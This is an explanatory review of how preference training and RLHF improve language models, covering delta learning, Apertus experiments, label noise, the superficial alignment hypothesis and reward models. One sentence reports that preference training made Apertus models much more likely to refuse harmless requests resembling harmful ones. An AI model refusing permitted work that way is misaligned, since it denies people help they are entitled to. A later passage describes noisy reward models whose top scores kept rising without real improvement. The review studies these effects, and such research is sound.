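Each preference pair for this model contained two answers to the same prompt, one from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The training always treated the larger model's answer as the better one, and no person judged the pairs. The developers call this approach delta learning and credit the idea to Geng and colleagues (2025).

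The developers also tested whether the good answers alone would have been enough. An earlier version of the model averaged 70.3. Further supervised training on the larger model's answers lowered that average to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, each paired with a bad one, raised it to 72.9. The developers suspect that the good answers were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from, so imitating them made the model worse. It could still learn from the difference between a good answer and a bad one.

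In the 32-billion-parameter version, accuracy kept rising during reinforcement learning while the preference score fell. On AlpacaEval, which uses a language model in place of human judges, the score rose from 69.1 to 78.6 with preference training, fell to 74.2 after reinforcement learning, and returned to 69.1 when the developers continued that stage for about three times as long. Over the same stages, the score on AIME 2025 rose from 66.2 to 70.7, 72.5 and finally 78.1.

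The other family comes from a project led by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the country's national supercomputing centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of teaching the 8-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. An AI judge supplied the preferences by scoring answers. In the "fixed" version of DPO, 24 other models had written these answers in advance, while in the "fresh" version, the model being trained wrote new ones throughout training.

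| Training added to the supervised examples | IFEval | Multi-IF (several turns and languages) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Preferences between fixed answers | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Preferences between fresh answers | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Automatic checks | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Automatic checks, then preferences between fresh answers | 89.6 | 84.5 |

A judge's opinion was almost as useful for instruction following as a program that checks, for example, whether an answer has exactly three paragraphs. This is surprising because such instructions are well suited to automatic checking. The judgements helped much more when they concerned the model's own current answers, probably because those contained the mistakes it was making.

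In the released models, preference training came after the automatic checks and produced a larger gain than they did on the benchmarks the team monitored during development. On six benchmarks the team had set aside, this advantage nearly disappeared at the smaller model size and reversed at the larger one.

| Gain in average score | 8B model, monitored tests | 8B model, set-aside tests | 70B model, monitored tests | 70B model, set-aside tests |
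|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Preference training | 5.5 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.7 |

The set-aside tests covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages but not chat or the use of software tools, where preference training had helped a lot. The smaller gains on them may therefore reflect the choice of tests as well as some tuning to the monitored ones. Preference training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval from 25.9 to 59.4 but lowered its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, from 75.2 to 66.7. Both models also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

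Other developers have had less success with similar data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that became less accurate when its developers ran DPO on preference pairs made for Olmo 3. The model sends each word through only some of its parts, and training included two mechanisms for spreading the work evenly among them. After the developers switched these off, DPO improved the answers without harming reasoning. The training setup, not the preferences, therefore caused the original failure.

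*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested training a small language model on pairs of answers, one from a strong model and one from a weak model. Five such combinations raised its average score by 0.55 points, compared with 3.18 for an existing preference dataset. A difference in quality is evidently not always enough, and the source of the answers also matters.

Benchmark scores also miss some changes. An accuracy score, for example, counts a hesitant mistake and a confident one the same. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed openly documented models, including Tülu 3, through supervised examples, preference training and automatic checks. The models concentrated more probability on their first word at each stage, and the paper argues that all three stages make false answers more confident.

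### Robots that learn from interventions

A person watching a robot can take the controls when it is about to fail and steer it back on course. The recording then shows how to recover from a mistake the robot makes. Ordinary demonstrations rarely contain such recoveries, because a skilled demonstrator rarely makes those mistakes.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that combines human interventions with reinforcement learning on real robots. Several groups have since built on the idea. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) says this line of work has greatly improved robots' performance on dexterous tasks. Among the variations it describes, one system requests human help when its policy is uncertain, another uses human corrections to learn how to recover during long tasks, and a third uses interventions to keep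 a large pretrained robot model away from unwanted motions.

RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence, also learns from failures that nobody corrected. *π*0.6* (2025) describes training that starts with demonstrations of many tasks, then adds the robot's own attempts and people's corrections. A second model, the value function, learns to predict how well an attempt will turn out. The program uses these predictions to mark whether each action led to a better result than expected. The policy receives this mark as an extra input during training, so it can learn from good and bad actions without confusing them. When the robot works on its own, the developer sets the mark to "better".

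Small improvements in the reliability of each step can greatly increase how often a whole task succeeds. Suppose a robot has to complete ten steps in a row to assemble a box, and each step works 95% of the time. The robot then finishes the box only 60% of the time. If corrections raise the reliability of each step to 99%, it finishes the box 90% of the time. The gain is four percentage points when measured by single steps and 30 when measured by finished boxes. If one step always fails, though, the robot finishes no boxes even if corrections perfect the other nine.

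A higher success rate after training may not be due to the interventions alone, because the robot has also practised, and reinforcement learning might have improved it without a person present. To isolate the value of the interventions, a second robot would need the same number of attempts and amount of computation, but no help. The final test also has to exclude interventions, or it measures the person and the robot together. *Semantics-to-Contact* adds that these systems do not explicitly deal with changes in what the robot sees, so a high success rate in one workspace may not hold in another.

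### Correcting wrong labels

In classification, people can improve a dataset by correcting its labels, and this can change a model's measured accuracy without changing the model. Suppose a classifier gives the right answer to 95% of yes-or-no questions, and 5% of the labels in the test set are wrong at random. The classifier matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

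If 5% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong at random, a classifier that is right 95% of the time scores only 90.5%, and correcting the labels raises its score to 95%. Random errors also narrow the measured gap between two classifiers. On the same test set, a classifier that is right 97% of the time scores 92.3%, so its true lead of two points is measured as 1.8.

Systematic errors are worse because they can reverse a ranking. For example, annotators labeling mushroom photographs might mistake one poisonous species, which appears in 5% of the photographs, for an edible one. A classifier that learned their mistake would score 100% on test labels from the same annotators, while one that identified every mushroom correctly would score 95%. If an expert corrected the labels, the scores would swap. The correction would be an improvement even though it lowered the first classifier's measured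 accuracy, because it would expose a dangerous error.

Correcting the training labels can change the model itself. A fair way to measure the effect is to train one model on the original labels and another on the corrected ones, then evaluate both on the same reliable test set. Shen, Sharma and Qin ran a similar test in reverse by flipping 30% of the labels in preference datasets. Restoring the original labels would raise the reward models' accuracy by 5% to 27% relative to its reduced level. However, these errors were random, and a model can average out random errors much more easily than a mistake that all the annotators share.

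Rechecking a whole dataset takes about as much work as labelling the same number of new examples. If new examples are easy to find, labelling them is often a better use of an expert's time, because the old labels remain available too. Correcting old labels makes more sense when examples are scarce, errors are systematic, or a program can flag suspicious labels. Suppose 500 labels out of 10,000 are wrong, and a program flags 1,000 labels that include 400 of the errors. An expert who checks only the flagged labels can reduce the error rate from 5% to 1% with a tenth of the work of rechecking them all.

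### How much of the gain comes from people

A model trained with feedback has also seen more examples and used more computation, so an improvement does not by itself show that the human judgements caused it. Extra computation alone is unlikely to explain InstructGPT's results. Training the largest version with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version was much smaller than the GPT-3 model it was compared with.

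The quantity of data cannot explain the results either. Ouyang and colleagues also trained one version of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, both public collections of language tasks with instructions. Judges preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, although its contractors had written or ranked answers to far fewer prompts. But the public collections consisted largely of easily scored tasks, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests. InstructGPT was trained on prompts from the same service as the test prompts, although from different customers. Part of its advantage may therefore have come from practising the right kinds of task rather than from what the contractors knew about good answers.

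Neither of the early studies shows that comparisons were the best use of the annotators' time. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford a control in which people spent the same effort writing high-quality summaries for the model to imitate. Such a control might have done well, given how poorly judges rated the posters' own summaries.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested the effect of human comments on only 100 summaries. A language model revised the summaries in response to the comments, and the team trained a model on the best revisions. Judges preferred this model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a control model trained on the original summaries. In a direct comparison, the model trained on revisions won 57% of the time, with a margin of error of five points. This suggests that the comments helped,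 but the result is too close to 50% to be conclusive.

The choice of judges also affects the result. Most of InstructGPT's judges were the contractors who had supplied its training data, under instructions from the same company. A model that had learned their particular tastes would score well with them even if nobody else liked it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired separate judges who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often as the contractors did. The team also trained reward models on data from four fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. The models predicted 69.6% of the new contractors' choices and 72.4% of the familiar ones', so only a small part of what they had learned was specific to individuals.

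However, the new judges came from the same recruitment firms, and the contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They also had to guess what each customer wanted, because they had not written most of the prompts. The test shows that the gains were not limited to the people who gave the feedback, but not that the customers would have made the same choices.

Language models often provide both the training preferences and the evaluation for the recent models. A Qwen model judged the answers used to train Apertus, and GPT-4.1 judged the AlpacaEval results. Using two judges is better than using one, but they may share biases, such as favoring long answers. The 70-billion-parameter model's chat answers nearly doubled in length during the first part of its preference training, from an average of 253 words or word fragments to 495. The gains in mathematics are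 easier to interpret because the tests have answer keys.

These experiments measure the value of preference training, not of human feedback, because no annotator compared the answers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) directly compared policies trained with human preferences and policies trained with AI preferences on three tasks: summarising, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. The results were comparable. AI preferences also improved on supervised training when the judge was the same size as the policy, and even when the judge was the model the policy had started from. In that last case, the model improved by learning from its own judgements, which could contain only what it was already able to work out.

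This is strong evidence that many routine human comparisons can be replaced, but weaker evidence that human information is unnecessary, because people have usually contributed to the AI judge. Developers supply written standards, in addition to any human feedback used in the judge's own training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes giving AI annotators almost the same guidelines as human annotators, along with up to eight examples that already had reliable labels. In the last stage of training for the smaller Apertus model, an AI judge used a published charter of principles to suggest improvements to each answer, and the model learned to answer as if it had already received those suggestions. The model's score on a test of agreement with the charter rose from 56.8 to 66.7.

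Equal results from human and AI labels also don't show that the two contain the same information. The emergency doctors in the study by Alur and colleagues made less accurate decisions than a simple risk score, but they knew things the score did not include. An AI judge could similarly match people on average while missing errors they would catch. A better test would be to train a model on AI labels and then measure whether adding human labels improves it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that AI judges can bring their own biases and overconfidence into training. It also describes recent work that combines plentiful but biased AI labels with a small number of careful human ones. People would then mainly supply the information that the AI judge lacks.

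## Whether feedback teaches new knowledge or selects what the model already has

Training on feedback can improve a model by teaching it something it did not know, or by showing it which of its existing abilities people want it to use. Many researchers think that selection accounts for most of the improvement in language models. Their argument has three steps:

1. A base model has already learned the necessary facts and skills from text.
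2. Feedback is tiny compared with that text.
3. Feedback therefore mostly selects among behaviours that the model already has.

Even a small amount of feedback can contain new knowledge. A four-digit door code holds only about 13 bits, but no one could learn it from general reading. The small size of feedback therefore doesn't prove by itself that feedback only selects what the model already has, so most of the dispute is about how much base models already know.

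### A thousand examples

The best-known version of the argument that feedback selects what a model already has is the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023). According to this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and later training teaches it which formats to use with people.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested whether a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining. The researchers trained LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with good answers. They took 750 of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection. The examples came to about 750,000 words or word fragments, while LLaMA's pretraining text had about 1.4 trillion, nearly two million times as many.

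People then compared the new model's answers to 300 prompts with those of leading chatbots. They judged its answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4 and 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The new model also did better than a LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples. On 20 prompts unlike anything in its training examples, the team rated 45% of its answers excellent, close to the 50% in a general sample. A model could hardly have learned to answer such varied questions from 1,000 examples, so most of the knowledge must have come from pretraining.

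But the examples contained a good deal of human judgement. The Stack Exchange answers had each earned a score of at least ten from the site's users, and the team filtered them further for length and style. In tests on a smaller model, this filtering clearly improved the results, while adding more examples of the same kind did little. The experiment used only demonstrations, so it does not show what comparisons would have added.

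### Style and skill

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that chat comparisons mostly reward style. They trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They then gave both models new GSM8K problems and had GPT-4o choose between their answers.

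| Training examples | Problems solved | GPT-4o preferred this model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| 1,000 mathematics solutions | 46.5% | 0.24% |

The judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong, so a high preference rate can't show that 1,000 examples are enough to bring out a skill.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 mathematics examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added thousands more. This is good evidence that a few examples don't bring out everything a model can do, though it is weaker evidence that the examples taught new reasoning. As the researchers acknowledge, the model may have been learning to use existing skills more reliably.

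In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert rejects the word "superficial" but accepts much of the selection view. He describes later training as elicitation, meaning that it draws out abilities the base model already had. He compares the base model to a racing car's chassis, which a team can keep all season while making the car much faster. For example, the developers of OLMoE, a small open model, raised its average benchmark score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged.

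Reinforcement learning can support either side. Lambert's earlier Interconnects essay, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, noted that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems could far surpass supervised training on millions of examples. This makes sense if the model already has the skills and only needs to learn when to use them, which is the elicitation view. But the November 2026 version of the textbook says this view is probably correct only for lighter training, not for the most advanced models, whose developers devote a growing share of their computation to reinforcement learning. The share was only about 5% for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model.

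Repeated selection can also produce what looks like a new ability, because gains in reliability compound over many steps, as they did for the robot assembling a box. A model that gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time would complete the proof about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it would succeed 36% of the time. The original model could already do every step, but its users would almost never have seen the whole proof. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how one defines the term.

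Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning and RLHF change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. Selection therefore alters the original model rather than adding a removable layer on top of it.

### Measuring adaptation by program length

Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity that researchers can at least estimate. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it:

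C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

C(T, δ | M) = the same, when the program can also use the weights of model M

The difference between C(T, δ) and C(T, δ | M) is the information that the model M contains about the task. A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would presumably be very long if written from scratch, because it would have to encode an understanding of English. If the program could use a good language model, it might only need to supply a suitable prompt. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that for many useful tasks C(T, δ) is large but C(T, δ | M) is small.

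This definition makes several kinds of evidence comparable. Some researchers had argued that adaptation is superficial because it needs few examples, others because it changes few parameters, and others because a good prompt can be enough. Each method can be treated as a program containing the examples, the changed parameters or the prompt, and the team measured that program's length in bits. They compressed the text using the model itself, so predictable wording added little to the length, and they did not count standard software libraries.

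They tried these methods on three base models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo 3 (7 billion and 32 billion). The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), translation from English to French, and following checkable instructions (IFEval).

| Task | Model | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Olmo 3 32B | 545 bytes | 72.2% correct |
| School mathematics | Olmo 3 32B | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% correct |
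| Translation | Olmo 3 7B | 499 bytes | 34.4 on BLEU, up from 22.6 |
| Following instructions | All three | Just over 1.25 megabytes | Each model's best result |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human translation. Without adaptation, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. Most of the 545 bytes was code for running the model, so the information about how to solve the problems took up very little space. The 151-kilobyte program is about the size of one photograph.

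Pretraining made these short programs possible. With a randomly initialised copy of Olmo 3 7B, none of the methods solved more than 1.1% of the mathematics problems, compared with 67.6% with the pretrained version. This is strong evidence that the base model supplies most of what the task requires.

Later training mainly made good performance easier to reach. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model, to reach its best mathematics score of 58.4%. After its developers trained it further, it reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. But that training included the practice problems for both mathematics and instruction following, which may explain part of the effect.

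Vergara-Browne and colleagues also use the framework to answer some critics. They can accept that more examples keep improving accuracy, because a higher score may need a longer program. They reply, too, to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which argues that earlier few-example studies had not fully validated the hypothesis. That paper counted knowledge as superficial if a model could use it after changes to its output layer alone, and found that such knowledge was not enough for reasoning tasks. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measurements, changing only the output layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, so it is a poor test of how much information a model needs.

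But the team declines to say how short a program must be to count as superficial. The framework also measures only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. A short program could take an enormous amount of data and computation to discover, just as a safe's combination is short but slow to guess.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on worked solutions, with the same 13 numbers, reached only 83%. The researchers' explanation is that a demonstration makes the model learn incidental wording along with the method, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

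Finding those 26 bytes took far more feedback than 26 bytes can store. The model attempted 7,500 problems four times each, in three passes, and received a right-or-wrong signal for every attempt. Those 90,000 signals carried at most one bit each, or 11.25 kilobytes in total.

These were automatic checks, not human judgements, and the model had already learned to follow instructions. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. In a second set of experiments, the same model rose from 88.2% to 91.8% on the school problems, so the gain depends heavily on the set-up. The improvement was clearer across six tests that included harder problems. Training only 13 numbers raised the average there from 40.3 to 50.1, while training the whole model raised it to 55.2.

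### What 10,000 comparisons could supply

Human answers to 10,000 comparisons hold at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. If annotators agreed as often as InstructGPT's did, each answer would carry about 0.36 bits by the earlier estimate, for a total of about 450 bytes. The 151-kilobyte program is at least 120 times larger than the answers, which might suggest that comparisons carry too little information to produce such a good mathematician.

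That conclusion would be wrong, because the program lengths are only upper bounds. No procedure can calculate the true minimum for every task, so researchers can only report the shortest program they have found, and a much shorter one may exist. The 545-byte program already fits within the 1.25 kilobytes and solves 72.2% of the problems. But that does not prove 10,000 votes would be enough, because the votes may be about the wrong things.

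The comparisons also include the text of the answers. Suppose each answer has 100 words and each word is as unpredictable to the model as a coin toss. The 20,000 answers then hold two million bits, or 250 kilobytes. If another model wrote them, they can contain facts and methods that the model in training lacks, and training it to favour the better answer can teach it some of these. If the model itself wrote them, they contain no outside knowledge, because a developer could recreate them by running the model on the same prompts with the same random numbers. Only the prompts and the votes would be new.

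The prompts can matter a good deal, since ten thousand customer requests show what people use the model for even if nobody votes on the answers. A fair measurement of what the annotators added would therefore compare two training runs on the same prompts and answers, one with real votes and one with random votes.

### Why a reward model can help without adding information

RLHF presents a related puzzle. The reward model's scores for new answers look like additional feedback, but by the data processing inequality they cannot contain any more information about what people want than the comparisons did:

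I(R; T | M) ≤ I(F; T | M)

Here M is the starting model, F is the set of comparisons, R is the reward model and T is what people want. The training program computes R from F, M and perhaps some random numbers, so R cannot contain more information about T than F and M together do. The same limit applies to the text the policy later writes and the scores the reward model gives it.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why fitting a reward model first often works better than training the policy directly on the comparisons. They prove that under ideal conditions the two approaches give the same policy. The main condition is that reward models and policies can express exactly the same set of scores, where a policy's score for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. Training must also find the exact optimum.

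The earlier example, in which 73 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, shows why. The reward model scores A one point higher than B, so with β at 1 and a starting model that gives both answers equal probability, the best policy makes A 2.7 times as likely as B. Direct training sets the difference between the two log probabilities to one, which gives the same ratio. A related theorem covers DPO with any starting model, provided the policy can represent the solution. Neither result depends on the number of comparisons.

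In practice, the two approaches gave different results when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, on about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries from the study by Stiennon and colleagues. One policy learned directly from the comparisons using DPO. For the other, the team fitted a reward model to the same comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained with the reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this gap stayed about the same when the team used only a fraction of the comparisons.

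The team tested several explanations. The policies had the same starting model, training algorithm and number of updates, so extra training was not the cause. Nearly tripling the amount of data that the reward model labelled barely helped. The reward model also did not need a wide variety of summaries. Even when the starting model had written all the original summaries, a reward model could further improve a policy that had already learned from the same comparisons.

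The explanation that survived these tests is the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to make the right turn at every junction. If judging follows a simpler rule than producing, a learner may need fewer comparisons to find that rule. Reinforcement learning can then search only among policies that do well by a simple rule, rather than every policy that fits the comparisons. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

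If this account is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The team tried two such cases. In the first, the summaries were two words long, and the reward model improved the win rate by about one point. In the second, the target was ROUGE-L, a version of the ROUGE score. A judge would have to memorise the reference summary for every post, and could then write it out. The reward model brought no improvement in this case.

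Both results fit the prediction, but the tests also changed other things. GPT-4o supplied the preferences for the two-word summaries, and such short texts leave less room for one policy to beat another. All the experiments used fairly small models and one collection of posts, so the explanation is plausible but not yet well established. It also cannot apply to every task, because checking some answers, such as a drug dose, may be as hard as producing them.

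A policy can improve considerably without any new information from people. The reward model made the information in the existing comparisons easier to use. The size of an improvement is therefore a poor guide to how much information the annotators provided.

### Students that outdo their teachers

Selection is easiest to see when a model becomes better than the source of its labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, was an early demonstration with language models. The team trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker, roughly GPT-2-level model. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reached when trained on correct labels. The weak labels could not have taught GPT-4 skills that the weak model lacked, so the improvement must have come from abilities GPT-4 already had.

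A simplified calculation shows how a student can outperform the teacher whose inaccurate labels it learns from. Suppose the student can already sort reviews by any of 1,024 rules, one of which its teacher is trying to apply. Picking out that rule takes 10 bits. If the teacher's yes-or-no labels are right 80% of the time and the errors are random, each label carries at most 0.28 bits, so the student needs at least 36 of them. With enough labels, it can identify the rule and apply it perfectly, even though the teacher's labels were only 80% accurate. If the teacher's mistakes follow one of the 1,024 rules, the student may learn that rule instead.

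The method worked less well when GPT-4 had to predict which chatbot answers people preferred, recovering only about a tenth of the difference. This may be because the ability to do a task well is not enough to predict which of several good answers a particular group of annotators will choose.

In 2025, Geng and colleagues extended this idea by proposing the delta learning hypothesis, which says that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than what it can already produce. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. On 11 benchmarks, the trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model with the same base whose preference data came from much stronger models.

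Suppose, for example, that mathematical answers improve as they show more steps, up to about ten. The student shows six steps on average, its better teacher shows three, and its worse teacher shows one. If the student imitates the better teacher, it drops to three steps and gets worse. If it learns from comparing the two teachers' answers, it finds that more steps are better and may move from six to seven. In the Olmo 3 experiment, imitating the good answers likewise harmed the model, but comparing them with bad ones helped it.

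The comparison gives only a direction, so the student can't learn from it to stop at ten steps. It also gives the wrong direction if the larger teacher's answers are merely longer or more elaborate. Such pairs do not always help much, as the test of five other combinations mentioned earlier showed.

### What feedback has to add

Some targets, such as a user's private preferences, depend on information that no base model could have. Suppose someone has ten yes-or-no preferences about their assistant's replies, such as whether to use metric units and whether to include jokes. A capable model can already write in all 1,024 combinations, but it lacks the information to pick the one this person wants. If each preference is equally likely to go either way, the user has to supply 10 bits. If the model can predict each one with 90% confidence from what most people like, the user still has to supply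 about 4.7 bits.

This feedback selects an existing behaviour, but it also adds information by the earlier definition, because nobody could have predicted the choice from the training data. The contrast between selecting and teaching is therefore partly misleading. For example, a model may already be able to write a metric recipe but still need feedback to learn that this user wants one.

Facts newer than the training data are a clearer case of teaching. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after the cutoff of their Llama 3 model and wrote two questions about each. The first was directly about the event, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The second required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. They tested the base model and a version they had first trained, using only older facts, to answer questions in steps.

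| Source of the new facts | Base model, direct | Base model, two steps | Step-trained model, direct | Step-trained model, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the events | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| The relevant event in the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

The direct questions are a weak test of fine-tuning because the training examples used the same questions. The two-step questions are a better test, and both models did much better on them after learning about the events. Practice with older facts also helped the step-trained model use the new ones. It gained slightly more than the base model from fine-tuning (28 points versus 25) and twice as much when the event was in the prompt (44 versus 22).

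Comparisons are a poor way to teach such facts, because an annotator can only choose from what the model has written. If the model names the right artist once in 1,000 attempts and an annotator sees four answers, there is only a 0.4% chance that any of them is right. The annotator could spend hours rejecting wrong names without ever supplying the right one, which would take a few seconds to type.

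## Errors and systematic biases in human judgements

Annotators sometimes pick the worse of two answers. Careless mistakes vary from person to person, so a developer can correct for them by asking several people. Other mistakes happen because most readers like the same feature, such as a confident tone, and asking more people then only makes the wrong choice look more certain.

### Random error and shared error

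Suppose that five judges compare two answers, and that each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) recall a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight.

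Now suppose that a fifth of the pairs are misleading, because the worse answer looks more impressive. Each judge is right only 30% of the time on these pairs and 80% of the time on the rest. A single judge still gets 70% of all pairs right, but voting helps much less.

| Pairs | One judge | Majority of five | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (80% of pairs) | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| Misleading (20% of pairs) | 30% | 16% | 0% |
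| All | 70% | 79% | 80% |

On the misleading pairs, a majority vote of five people is right less often than a single vote. A reward model has the same problem even if every pair gets only one vote, because it learns to predict what most people would choose.

### How often annotators agree

Shen and colleagues cite 76% agreement for the summarisation study, slightly above InstructGPT's 73%. Agreement is lower for HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers. The 50 people in Wu's experiment agreed with the recorded labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Agreement may be low partly because the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair are often very similar, or because people want different things.

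Agreement between annotators also depends on what they are asked to judge. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their annotators agreed more on whether an answer refused the request (0.94) than on whether it contained factual errors (0.64), which take more effort to check.

Wu also tested whether people notice when someone switches their choices. Participants picked the better of two chatbot answers and then explained why. In four trials per participant, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed 9% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant called the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, "specific and accurate".

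Wu concludes that the preferences behind RLHF are unstable. The experiment gives only limited support for this, because participants no longer saw the two answers side by side and may have forgotten which one they picked. Annotation programs also record choices immediately, so forgetting a choice later does not change the record. The result is more worrying for methods that learn from people's reasons, because people who readily justify a choice they did not make may also invent some of the reasons for their real choices.

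### How much noise a reward model tolerates

Shen and colleagues trained reward models with 30% of the labels reversed, and the models kept most of their accuracy. A simple example shows why. Suppose 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a developer reverses 30% of their votes at random. A then wins 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 59% of the time. Its lead in reward, measured in log-odds, falls from 1 to 0.37, but a reward model with enough data would still rank A first.

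Wu ran a similar test on HH-RLHF, using reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank faster, halving when Wu reversed 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Smaller gaps matter in RLHF because the penalty for drifting from the starting model then outweighs more of the possible improvements.

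Wu then had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored their choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the choices improved on a random pick, and with half of them reversed there was no improvement. The noisy model's top score still rose as it had more answers to choose from, necessarily, because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of two. A developer who watched only that score would have seen steady progress.

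The harm from labelling errors depends on which pairs are mislabelled as well as how many. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest gaps did fairly little damage, while reversing the 30% with the narrowest gaps made the reward model nearly useless. Real annotators do make more mistakes on close pairs, but this test was harsher than real life because it reversed every one of them, whereas annotators who guessed would get half of them right.

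Large errors can also escape notice in practice. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that was discovered only when someone inspected the data by hand months after its release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### Graded answers and models of reliability

One way to reduce random error is to let annotators give more than a yes-or-no answer. The developers of Llama 3 asked theirs to call the preferred answer "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". They then treated the top two grades as the same and threw the rest away. Liu and colleagues instead turn each grade into a number z between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie and 0.75 for "slightly better", and use it in the loss:

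loss = −z × log P(A over B) − (1 − z) × log P(B over A)

Suppose 80% of people would choose A if they had to pick one. The variance of a single vote is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If they could also declare a tie, counted as half a vote for A, and 60% chose A while 40% called it a tie, the average would still be 0.8 but the variance would fall to 0.06, so one vote with ties allowed would estimate the average as precisely as about 2.7 forced choices.

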